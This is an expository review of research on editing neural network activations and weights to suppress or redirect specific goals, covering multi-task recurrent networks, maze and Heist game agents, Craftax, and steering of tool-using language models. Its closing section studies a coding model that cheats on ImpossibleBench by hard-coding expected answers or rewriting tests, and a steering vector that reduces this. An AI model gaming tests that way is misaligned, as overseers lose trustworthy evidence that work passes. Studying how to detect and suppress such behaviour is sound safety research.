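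| Memory for categories | ReactCategoryPro | Choosing the stronger stimulus of the first type |
| Memory for angles | Choosing the stronger stimulus of the first type | ReactCategoryPro |

Silencing a group of units impaired the motifs that depended on it. In MemoryPro, silencing the delayed-response units barely changed the activation during the stimulus, but the ring no longer rotated towards the output. An evaluator who checked only whether the network had registered the stimulus would have missed the damage.

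The earlier 20-task design is a simpler case, in which some units serve a single task and others are shared. In two of its tasks, the network had to choose the stronger stimulus while ignoring one type of input. Each of these two tasks had its own group of units, and silencing that group disabled the task but left the other tasks intact. A third group served both tasks, and silencing it disrupted every task that involved comparing stimuli.

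These lesions work partly because softplus outputs are always positive, which makes each motif more likely to occupy its own units. Networks that use tanh, whose outputs can be positive or negative, spread their motifs across units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether the tasks in such networks are still separable. They used an 11-task network and a pair of tasks that share no computation: responding opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Their score rises when removing one part harms only its own task and falls when the removal also harms other tasks.

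In softplus networks, silencing units scored 0.59, and removing subspaces found by rotating the activation space scored 0.73. In tanh networks, silencing units scored 0.00 and removing such subspaces scored 0.37, which rose to 0.47 when the subspaces didn't have to be orthogonal. So edits to subspaces can be selective where edits to units fail. But the two tasks have nothing in common, so the result doesn't show that one can separate tasks that use the same ring.

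### Two ways to suppress a memory task

Suppose we want to stop the network from performing MemoryAnti and leave the other fourteen tasks alone. We could damage the ring attractor. If the ring is a perfect circle lying along two directions, d₁ and d₂, an activation on it has the form

h = h₀ + r(cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂),

where φ is the stored angle, h₀ the centre and r the radius. Ablating both directions at every step sends every angle to the same activation, so the memory is gone. Ablating only d₂ leaves cos φ, so the network can no longer distinguish 60 degrees from 300. Either edit stops MemoryAnti from working properly, but it also harms MemoryPro and every other task that stores an angle on the ring.

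Choosing a different direction within the ring won't help. MemoryAnti with a stimulus at 90 degrees and MemoryPro with a stimulus at 270 degrees put the activation at almost the same place on the ring, since both require a response at 270 degrees. In the terms of the worked example, the two behaviours' gradients along the ring are nearly the same, so protecting one prevents us from suppressing the other. The task signal, which stays on during the wait, still distinguishes the tasks.

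The other option is to change that signal. Because only one of its entries is 1, the signal for a task adds a fixed vector, one column of W_in, to the units' inputs at every step. This vector is effectively a steering vector that the network learned in training. If r_Pro and r_Anti are the columns for the two tasks, adding r_Pro − r_Anti whenever the network receives the MemoryAnti signal makes it perform MemoryPro instead, so it responds at 90 degrees rather than 270. The ring stays intact, and the network performs the other tasks as before because their inputs don't change.

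Driscoll and colleagues didn't test this edit, but one of their experiments comes close to its reverse. They trained networks on the fourteen other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only a new column for MemoryAnti, and the networks learned the task. Training beforehand on only two tasks worked about as well, as long as one involved reversing direction and the other involved memory. When the earlier tasks didn't include a reversal, learning was slow and variable. A task vector can therefore switch on a whole task without altering the shared parts, if those parts already exist.

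Suppressing a task this way has several requirements:

- The network must have a signal that identifies the task, and later computation must depend on it. If the network could also infer the task from the stimulus, changing the signal might have little effect.
- The change has to come early enough. Once the ring holds 270 degrees, switching to the MemoryPro signal would probably not restore 90.
- Something has to replace the old signal. Setting it to zero would put the network in a condition that it never met in training, with unpredictable results.

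Even when it works, this edit blocks access to a task but leaves the network capable of performing it. All the parts of MemoryAnti remain, and a single new vector can recombine them. This may not require training, since the 20-task network performed its version of MemoryAnti when researchers combined the signals of three other tasks. They took the signal for responding from memory in the ordinary direction, subtracted the signal for the same response without the memory delay, and added the signal for a reversed response without the delay. Damaging the ring is harder to undo but also impairs several other tasks.

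### How a perturbation travels

To predict side effects, we need to know where a change in the activation goes next. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, shows that neither the network's ordinary activity nor its local stability settles this. The example uses two tiny linear networks with activations (x, y). In one of them,

x_new = ax + cy and y_new = by.

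The other is identical except that c = 0. If y starts at zero, it stays at zero, and both networks produce the same activity. They also have the same eigenvalues, a and b, which describe how quickly disturbances fade. Raising y by one unit has no effect on x when c = 0, but otherwise it changes x by c(aᵏ − bᵏ)/(a − b) after k steps. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 1, x has risen by 1 after one step and by about 1.5 after three, even though the disturbance in y has shrunk to 0.125 by then. A researcher who had only recorded the two networks' activity could not have known that editing y was safe in only one of them.

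The Green's operator describes how small changes in a network's activation affect its later activations over a whole trial. Let Jₜ be the matrix that maps a small change in the activation at step t to the resulting change at the next step. The product Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₛ then maps a small change at step s to its effect at a later step t, and the operator contains these products for every pair of steps. Hazelden computed it for a 256-unit network trained on the fifteen tasks and compared the network's responses across tasks.

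Tasks known to share motifs tended to respond to perturbations in similar ways. Response similarity identified related task periods with a score of 0.920, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was better than overlap in activity (0.852), but worse than the simpler unit-variance measure that Driscoll and colleagues used (0.941). The perturbation analysis does add information about directions and timing. For example, the two category tasks can amplify perturbations by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions, even though Driscoll and colleagues found that they share attractors. There may therefore be an edit that affects one task more than the other.

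Before training, about 0.05% of the response appeared at long delays. After training, the share was 35% in MemoryPro but only 1.7% in a task that requires an immediate response. An edit made at one moment of a memory task can therefore have effects much later, which an evaluator who measures too soon would miss. The analysis holds only for small changes, and Hazelden doesn't claim that it uniquely predicts which tasks will interfere with one another.

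### Encouraging separate modules with sparsity

Shared dynamics can also cause interference during training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) show in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* that when a fixed point appears or changes stability, a single direction of change can dominate learning, so that some subtasks improve while others stall or get worse. This raises the question of whether training could push a network towards more separable parts.

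In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) penalized the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. Their main network, which was not recurrent, had three layers of 300 units and computed five functions of two inputs at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). After training, they silenced each weight in turn and measured the effect on each function. For each function, they took the most influential quarter of the weights in each matrix as its module. Keeping only one module largely preserved its function and reduced accuracy on the others.

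The penalty had its greatest effect in the deepest layer, where a score for how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular functions rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with it. The first layer remained mostly shared. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less selective modules.

The researchers also passed the output of the addition module to the multiplication module and recovered a(a + b) without retraining. At the two strongest penalties they tried, the combined modules matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy. Deleting the module for a composite skill therefore may not remove the skill if its components remain, although here the researchers had to connect the components themselves. Suppressing a goal also means deleting one module and keeping the rest, which is the reverse of the main test. Modules could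 share weights that several functions need, so deleting one module could harm the others.

### Reuse in language models

Language models also reuse parts across tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how close the text is to a target length. They first identified the heads in prompts that asked for a sentence with a given number of words. The model also uses these heads when it continues DNA sequences, formats tables, and has to infer the target length from earlier examples. Disabling the heads to stop one of these behaviours could therefore impair the others.

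A behaviour's circuit is the set of model components that matter for it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, silencing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than silencing another task's circuit, depending on how they identified the components. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example. So whole components are too widely shared to target one task, and a fixed list of neurons misses most of what the model uses on any given example. These results don't rule out a selective linear edit, because silencing a whole block is far cruder than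 removing one direction from its output.

Similar geometry does not prove that two tasks share a computation. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) describes tests of a Qwen model's circuits for cyclic tasks, such as finding the day twelve days after Wednesday. The circuits acted on similar circular representations, but one could replace another only for certain operations.

The fifteen-task networks are a favourable case for controlling behaviour through a task signal because they have at most a few hundred units and an explicit input identifies the task throughout each trial. A language model has to infer the task from its prompt, and a game agent may receive no label for the goal it has learned. To make the same kind of edit in those systems, a researcher would first have to find an internal equivalent of the task signal and show that the network's later computation depends on it.

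## Game-playing agents: a goal with its own channels and goals that share them

A game-playing agent usually receives only a view of the game, with no task signal. To change its destination with a linear edit, a researcher first has to find where the network represents that destination, if it does so anywhere.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed an ambitious use for such a representation, called "retargeting the search". Suppose a trained system contains a general search procedure that takes a goal as input and works out how to reach it. A researcher who found the stored goal could replace it with another and leave the search procedure unchanged.

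Redirecting an agent in this way differs from suppressing one of its goals, because the agent may return to its old goal in the next maze. Researchers have edited agents in three games (Maze, Heist and Craftax), mostly to redirect them, but the experiments also provide evidence about suppression.

### A maze agent with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the maze agent mentioned earlier as an example of goal misgeneralisation. Its network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million weights and no memory. At each step it takes in an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. During training, the cheese always lay within the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese lies elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and towards the top right corner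 in others.

The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top right corner usually split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In about 5,200 runs in mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. The straight-line distance seemed to matter even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect how long the trip takes. The agent's preference for cheese therefore varies in strength from maze to maze, so researchers need to test many mazes to tell whether the goal was suppressed or was already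 weak.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every part of an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the image. About halfway through the maze network, the activation consists of 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose positive values followed the cheese when they moved it.

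To test whether the agent's choices depend on these channels, they used resampling, which replaced the 11 channels' values in a run on one maze with their values from a run on another. The rest of the network then ran as usual. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as though the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same.

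The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's choices, and so does a second measurement. Over all the free squares of 30 mazes, resampling changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the second maze was random, and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference. This supports the idea that the 11 channels are special, but about 70% of their effect remained when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues describe the result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. The average may understate how much the location matters, since at many squares the agent would make the same move wherever the cheese was.

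### Redirecting the agent with one number

The researchers clamped a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5 in channel 55, one of the 11. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

The edits gave only partial control over where the agent went. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each free square in turn, and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct route to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average per-step score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a pause or a wrong turn only about 2.6% of the time, although it might still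 arrive after a detour. The edit worked less well for squares further from the route to the top right corner. The scores also don't measure how well the edit works when cheese is present.

Placing actual cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. The researchers infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits besides the 11 channels. This is plausible, since the cheese can affect the agent only through the network's activations. But raising a single number only crudely imitates the effect of real cheese on those channels, so a more realistic edit to the same 11 might reduce the difference.

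When the resampled channels were copied from a maze with the cheese far from the top right corner, the agent often went to the corner instead of the implied cheese location, much as it does when real cheese is far from the corner. The channels seem to carry information about where the cheese is, but whether the agent goes there also depends on other factors. An edit can therefore move the target without changing how much the agent favours it.

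### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also built a steering vector, the cheese vector, from a single pair of inputs:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese),

with the agent at its starting square in both. They then subtracted v from the activation at every step in that maze. At the starting square this is trivial, because h(with cheese) − v is exactly the activation without cheese. At other squares the agent's position has changed the activations, so nothing guarantees that the same vector will still work.

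The edit usually suppressed the agent's pursuit of the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, and the probability of other actions hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the edit's effect wasn't simply damage.

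The rise in corner visits does not necessarily mean that the edit strengthened the corner goal, since the two routes compete at the decision square. To check, the researchers compared the edited agent with an unedited agent whose maze had no cheese. In some mazes the two behaved almost identically at every square, so the extra corner visits are just what the agent does when there is no cheese, and the edit has no visible side effect. In a few other mazes the behaviour differed, so "hiding the cheese" describes the edit only approximately. The researchers give examples of both outcomes but no count, so the size of the typical side effect is unknown.

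Within one maze, subtracting the vector has nearly the same effect as suppressing the goal. But a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and adding the vector doesn't make the agent seek cheese more. Both facts fit the idea that the vector affects whether the network registers cheese at a particular place, not the disposition to seek it. Adding the vector would then change little when the network already registers the cheese, and subtracting it would no longer cancel the network's response to cheese that has moved.

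Averaging over many mazes, the usual way to make a steering vector more general, would probably not help. If the cheese were in a different place in each of a hundred mazes, each place would contribute only about a hundredth of the average, so subtracting the average would barely weaken the signal at the cheese's actual location. A general edit would have to lower the cheese-tracking channels at every location. The researchers did this to channel 55 by setting it to zero everywhere, which weakened cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. A goal with its own channels can still be hard to suppress if it has many of them.

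Mini and colleagues built a similar vector for the top right corner, from the difference between a maze with an added path to the extreme top right and the original maze. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. The cheese vector works when subtracted but not when added. Both results contradict the linear formula from the worked example, which predicts that reversing an edit reverses its effect. Finding that a vector strengthens a goal when added is therefore weak evidence that subtracting it will suppress the goal. In an example maze, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector combined their effects, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the two to interfere.

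### Four targets in the same channels

In the maze game Heist, an agent must collect up to three keys in order (blue, green, then red) and open a lock with each before it can reach a gem. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network with five convolutional layers that mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

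To see how the network distinguishes the targets, the researchers put one item at the end of a T-shaped maze. At each step of the agent's walk, they recorded the activations four times, with the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem in that place. The same channels responded to all four items, at different average levels, and no item had separate channels of its own. The four levels rose and fell together during the walk, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because the maze and the agent's moves were the same in all four recordings.

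Suppose the network uses the simplest version of this arrangement and stores its current target as the value of a single coordinate, with −4 for the blue key, −3 for the green key, −2 for the red key and −1 for the gem. Adding 1 changes the target from blue to green, but also from green to red and from red to the gem. Ablating the coordinate erases the distinction among all four. Clamping it sends the agent to one target whatever it was pursuing before. All three edits redirect the agent, but none removes only the blue-key goal. To do that, an edit would have to act only when the value is near −4.

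In a layer with 32 channels, each of the four items can have its own pattern of levels, and these patterns can point in different directions even if every channel contributes to all of them. Removing a direction might then be selective even when silencing a channel is not, as Saha and colleagues found in their tanh networks. The shared channels in the Heist network therefore do not by themselves show whether the targets share a direction.

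### One offset for a whole layer

The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer, which is vector addition with a steering vector whose entries are all equal. They tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four items in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them.

Without an edit, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, following the order it had learned in training. Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a sent it to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key only 52% of the time, and no offset in that layer sent it to the gem more than about 3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the red key is difficult to target because it was always the last key in training. At the largest offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, though it usually still reached an item.

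Other layers gave different results:

| Layer | Accuracy of a probe for the current target | Results of offsets |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20.0% | Gem first in up to 50% of trials |
| conv2a | 96.6% | Red first in up to 75%, gem in up to 12% |
| conv4a | 97.6% | Green first in up to 94%, red in up to 52%, gem in up to 3% |

In conv2a, an offset of +0.3 led the agent to the red key, whereas in conv4a a negative offset did. The researchers found the useful values by trying many, and they say it is hard to predict which value will lead to which item. Offsets moved the agent to the gem most often in conv1a, where a linear probe could not identify the current target. This could be another case in which changing a layer's activations can redirect the agent even though a probe cannot read the target from them. However, the researchers also found single channels in conv1a that detected particular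 items with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer could in principle ignore every other channel, so its poor score may reflect how it was fitted more than what the layer contains.

The offset clearly stops the agent from choosing the blue key first, but its effect on the agent's interest in the green key is less clear. Green comes next in the trained order, so the agent might choose it whenever it doesn't choose blue, even if the edit did nothing to green itself. Because every trial offered all four items, the results don't show whether the edit changed the agent's interest in green. It would help to test an unedited agent in a cross maze with no blue key, like the comparison Mini and colleagues made with the cheese. A maze containing only the blue key would show whether the offset had suppressed that goal or just moved it down the order.

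### Spatial gating

The thesis attributes the offsets to a mechanism it calls spatial gating. In a single channel of conv4a, the strongly negative regions follow the corridors the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an item, the values around it jump to nearly zero. In channel 18, the average over the whole maze rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the items.

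If so, adding a positive number throughout the layer makes the start of an episode resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the agent should be looking for the green one. This explains the shift from blue to green, but not the shift to red under a negative offset, which should make the episode look earlier than its beginning. The researchers suggest some kind of wraparound but say they are uncertain.

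To test the mechanism, they clamped the activations to zero in the regions around three arms of the cross maze. The agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of trials, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the items, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whatever those contained. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough for this effect, and leaving out just one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

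The thesis describes the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future targets until it is time to pursue them. The clamping results favour the first description. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent to it, but the agent stayed away.

These experiments are the strongest causal evidence in the thesis, partly because zero is a normal value for these channels. Late in an episode, their values are near zero across most of the maze. The experiments also show that the edit controls a place. Clamping the region around the blue key will keep the agent from collecting it, but the agent will also avoid anything else in that region, and the edit won't apply to a key somewhere else. The cheese vector was similarly tied to a location. No edit to either agent has yet selectively suppressed pursuit of one kind of object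 wherever it appears.

### Why sparse autoencoders found no separate targets

The network may keep a separate direction for each target, which the channels then mix. If so, sparse autoencoders should be able to recover the separate directions, and the researchers expected them to. They trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many dictionary entries as the layer had channels. The agent achieved 99.6% of its original performance when reconstructions replaced the real activations in conv4a, and 102% when they did so in conv3a.

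The SAE dictionaries did not give each target its own entry either. The researchers clamped one entry at a time, at one location, and recorded which item the agent pursued. A single entry could lead the agent to several different items depending on the clamped value, just as a single channel could. If the network varies the level of one direction, an SAE doesn't need four entries to represent four levels, because one entry at four strengths gives the same reconstruction. The researchers conclude that the network distinguishes targets by level, and that the sharing isn't a by-product of squeezing many features into few channels.

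This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. A dictionary with four times as many entries as channels and almost perfect reconstruction might nearly copy the original channels, and it would then reproduce their sharing whatever the cause. Most of the successful clamps also used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so, like the extreme clamps in Claude 3 Sonnet, they don't show what the network does in ordinary play. The researchers acknowledge the same doubt about the offsets, since even a reliable offset may work through a different pathway from the one the agent normally uses to select its target.

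Most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network in one game. The spatial gating pattern appeared in copies from other stages of training, but the details of individual channels changed, so an edit designed for one copy might fail on another. The thesis suggests that networks with one objective may develop dedicated channels and networks with several may share them. The comparison with the cheese channels can't establish this, because the maze network also had three times as many convolutional layers and learned from a fixed set of 100,000 levels, while the Heist network had an unlimited supply. The maze agent also had a second destination, the corner, and nobody has identified channels for it.

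### An agent whose activations may hold no goal

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. An agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each of a long list of achievements. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* describes an attempt to change the goal of an agent trained on this game by reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning from rewards by trial and error. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights and access to its recent observations, and it was trained for a billion steps.

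The researchers looked for goals by training linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. What the agent can see and is carrying usually makes its next move obvious, so a probe can predict it without finding any goal in the network. When the researchers used the probes' directions as steering vectors, the agent did not take up other goals. They conclude that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly.

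By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on an agent's activations did far better than probes on its raw observations. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, so the activations contained something like a plan.

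Bush and colleagues steered the agent by adding a probe's direction vectors at squares they wanted it to step onto, or the probe's "never" vector at squares they wanted it to avoid. The agent formed and carried out a different plan, even when the new route was needlessly long. It still tried to get the boxes onto the targets, so the edit redirected the agent without suppressing its goal.

### A choice that leaves no difference to subtract

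The failed steering in Craftax doesn't rule out a linear edit that would have worked. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) gives a simple case in which standard steering vectors fail although a good one exists. A small network without memory moves through a grid to a goal that it can reach by an upper or a lower route. Adding the difference in means between successful trips by the two routes barely changed how often the network took the upper route (41%, compared with 43% before).

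Both routes begin at the same square, so at the fork the network receives the same observation and computes the same activation h, and the difference is h − h = 0. The activations differ only at squares after the choice. The average difference therefore reflects where the agent ended up and contains no information about what made it turn. The cheese vector avoided this problem because its two inputs differed in something the agent could observe at the start.

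Poupart and colleagues build their vector from gradients instead. For trips that the agent itself has taken, the vector is

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability the network gives to action a on observation o, G is a score for what followed, and b is a baseline such as the average score. The gradient is the direction in which to move the activation to make that action more likely. Going up and going down have different gradients at the fork even though they share an activation, so the method can distinguish them. The vector it produced raised the use of the upper route to 82%, close to the 86% from retraining the weights. In the other direction it raised the use of the lower route from 57% to 83%. The average trip became only slightly longer, from 4.36 steps to 4.54 when the agent favoured the upper route, so the edit changed the agent's route and preserved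 its ability to reach the goal.

The same study's chess experiments provide evidence about side effects. The researchers made separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles for each tactic, and added them to a network that imitates human players of moderate strength. On average, a tactic's own vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and all three vectors together multiplied it by about 2.2. Even the tactic that gained least from the combination improved about 1.5 times as much as with its own vector alone.

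Poupart and colleagues count this as a success, since they wanted to combine the improvements, but it suggests a problem for selective control. The vectors for pins and skewers must also have helped with forks, perhaps because all three promote some general skill at finding tactical moves. Subtracting the fork vector to suppress forks might well weaken pins and skewers too, although the researchers did not test this.

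### Transplanting weights

The Craftax researchers had more success when they changed the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each rewarded for only one of 12 things, such as killing cows, making torches, mining coal or placing stone on water. During this training, a penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The researchers then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.

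Copying 500 to 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01% to 1%) from the retrained copy was enough to make the original agent as good as that copy at the new task. When the researchers repeated the extra training with the same reward and different random seeds, many of the same weights changed the most, far more than would by chance. The changes therefore seem related to the particular task rather than arbitrary.

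Different tasks also changed some of the same weights. The overlap was large for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which require similar exploration and fighting. Even so, when the researchers copied the changes for two tasks into the agent together and averaged any weights that both tasks had changed, the agent mostly kept its improvement on both.

The researchers doubt that they found a place where the agent stores its current goal. A transplant may just strengthen the agent's existing reflexes, such as attacking a cow when one is near. Each set of weights belongs to one task, and the agent has no common location where someone could write an arbitrary new goal. On this account, retargeting in Wentworth's sense is impossible for this agent because it has no general search procedure to redirect, but it might still be possible to suppress one reflex at a time.

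Nobody has shown that yet. The experiments measured only how much reward the agent earned on each new task, not whether a transplant weakened old behaviours. A direct test would subtract the changes for one task from the original weights and then measure the agent on all 12 tasks. Subtracting the changes for hunting zombies would be especially informative, because if the weights shared with hunting skeletons govern fighting in general, the agent should get worse at hunting both.

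## Agents that use tools and move robots

Language models that call tools and related models that control robots receive their tasks in words. Developers mostly want to adjust how these agents carry out a task, such as how readily an assistant acts without asking or how high a robot arm lifts a bowl. The evidence therefore concerns traits and behaviours more than goals, but it comes from much larger networks than those of the game agents, and from physical robots, where small errors can build up.

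### Five traits of a tool-using model

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering vectors for five traits of the language model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (trying new approaches and tolerating uncertainty) and deference (following instructions literally and not challenging the user).

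Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one to bring out a trait and one to suppress it. A sparse autoencoder turned the model's activation at the last token of each prompt into a list z of strengths, one for each of 16,384 dictionary entries. Yap then fitted a linear probe, wᵀz + b, to predict 1 for the prompts that bring out the trait and 0 for the others. Each dictionary entry j also has a direction dⱼ in the model's own 2,048-dimensional activation space. Adding up these directions, weighted by the probe, gives the steering vector:

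v = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ.

If the probe gave a weight of 2 to one entry, −1 to another and 0 to the rest, the vector v would be 2d₁ − d₂. Yap preferred moving the model's activation along v to changing the entries because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 or 96 strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. Strengthening an entry that stays below the cutoff would do nothing, but the activation can move along v by any amount.

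The test had 50 scenarios in which the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector at strength 2 cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Cohen's d for that rise (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. At strength 5, the model called no tools.

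The risk vector failed, although its probe was accurate. The probe explained 79.5% of the variance in its labels, and the tool-use probe, which used the same autoencoder at the same layer, explained 79.2%. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, the model made 4.00 tool calls per scenario, not counting questions. The effect size was d = 0.39 because the number of calls varied widely between scenarios. The risk vector reduced questions without increasing other calls, and the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios.

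Adding the risk direction changed the model's behavior, though not in the way we would expect from its label, so Yap overstates the result in calling the direction causally inert. A random vector of the same length might have had a similar effect, but Yap doesn't report testing one.

### Acting or asking

Yap also measured how each vector affected all five traits. The table gives Cohen's d for each vector at strength 2:

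| Trait measured | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

By this measure, adding any of the five vectors, including the one for deference, made the model more autonomous and less deferential. None had its largest effect on its own trait, and the persistence vector made the model less persistent. Yap concludes that all five mainly move the model along one axis, from asking the user to acting independently.

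Part of this pattern comes from how autonomy and deference are scored. A run scores 1 for autonomy if it contains no questions to the user and 1 for deference if it contains any, so the last row must be the first with its signs reversed. A run with no tool calls also scores 1 for autonomy, because it contains no questions. This may explain why the persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy, since at higher strengths they mostly stopped the model from doing anything.

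The tool-use measure is better evidence because it counts only calls that aren't questions. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors raised it by 0.62 to 1.00. The persistence and risk vectors raised it by only about 0.25, which was not statistically significant. So the evidence for a shared axis is reasonably good for the first three vectors and weak for the other two.

The three effective vectors seem to share an effect on whether the model acts, but they led it to take different actions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

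The vectors hardly overlap. The cosine similarity between any two of them, which is 0 for orthogonal vectors and 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was never above 0.086. But orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect. If the gradient of the "act instead of asking" score is (0.7, 0.7), then adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the score by 0.7. Making the vectors more orthogonal would therefore not separate the traits.

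The low cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because Yap built the vectors at four layers, and the same direction can mean different things at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine was −0.065.

### Suppressing cheating in a coding model

Yap only added vectors. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, is closer to suppressing an unwanted goal. It concerns a coding model that sometimes cheats, for example by writing in the answers that the tests expect or by rewriting the tests. The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the written description, so a program can pass only by violating the description. The edit subtracts a difference-in-means vector for cheating at several layers, either only while the model reads the prompt or throughout the run.

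| Steering | Cheating, all 103 tasks | Legitimate solves, all 103 tasks | Cheating, high-cheating subset | Legitimate solves, high-cheating subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% | – | – |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 50% |

On the full set, steering during the prompt cut cheating and legitimate solves by about half each. A model that had become worse at finishing tasks would show the same pattern. Steering throughout was more selective, cutting cheating by 87% and legitimate solves by 42%. But legitimate solves still fell by almost ten percentage points, while cheating fell by about seven, so the edit counts as selective only if the tolerance is very loose.

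On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, steering during the prompt removed all cheating, while steering throughout preserved more legitimate solves. The thesis's abstract gives unsteered rates only for the full set, which can't serve as a baseline for a subset chosen for its high rate of cheating, so the subset's figures compare the two ways of steering but don't show how many legitimate solves either one lost. The figures are all multiples of one sixteenth. If the subset had 16 tasks, the two methods differed in cheating by one task.

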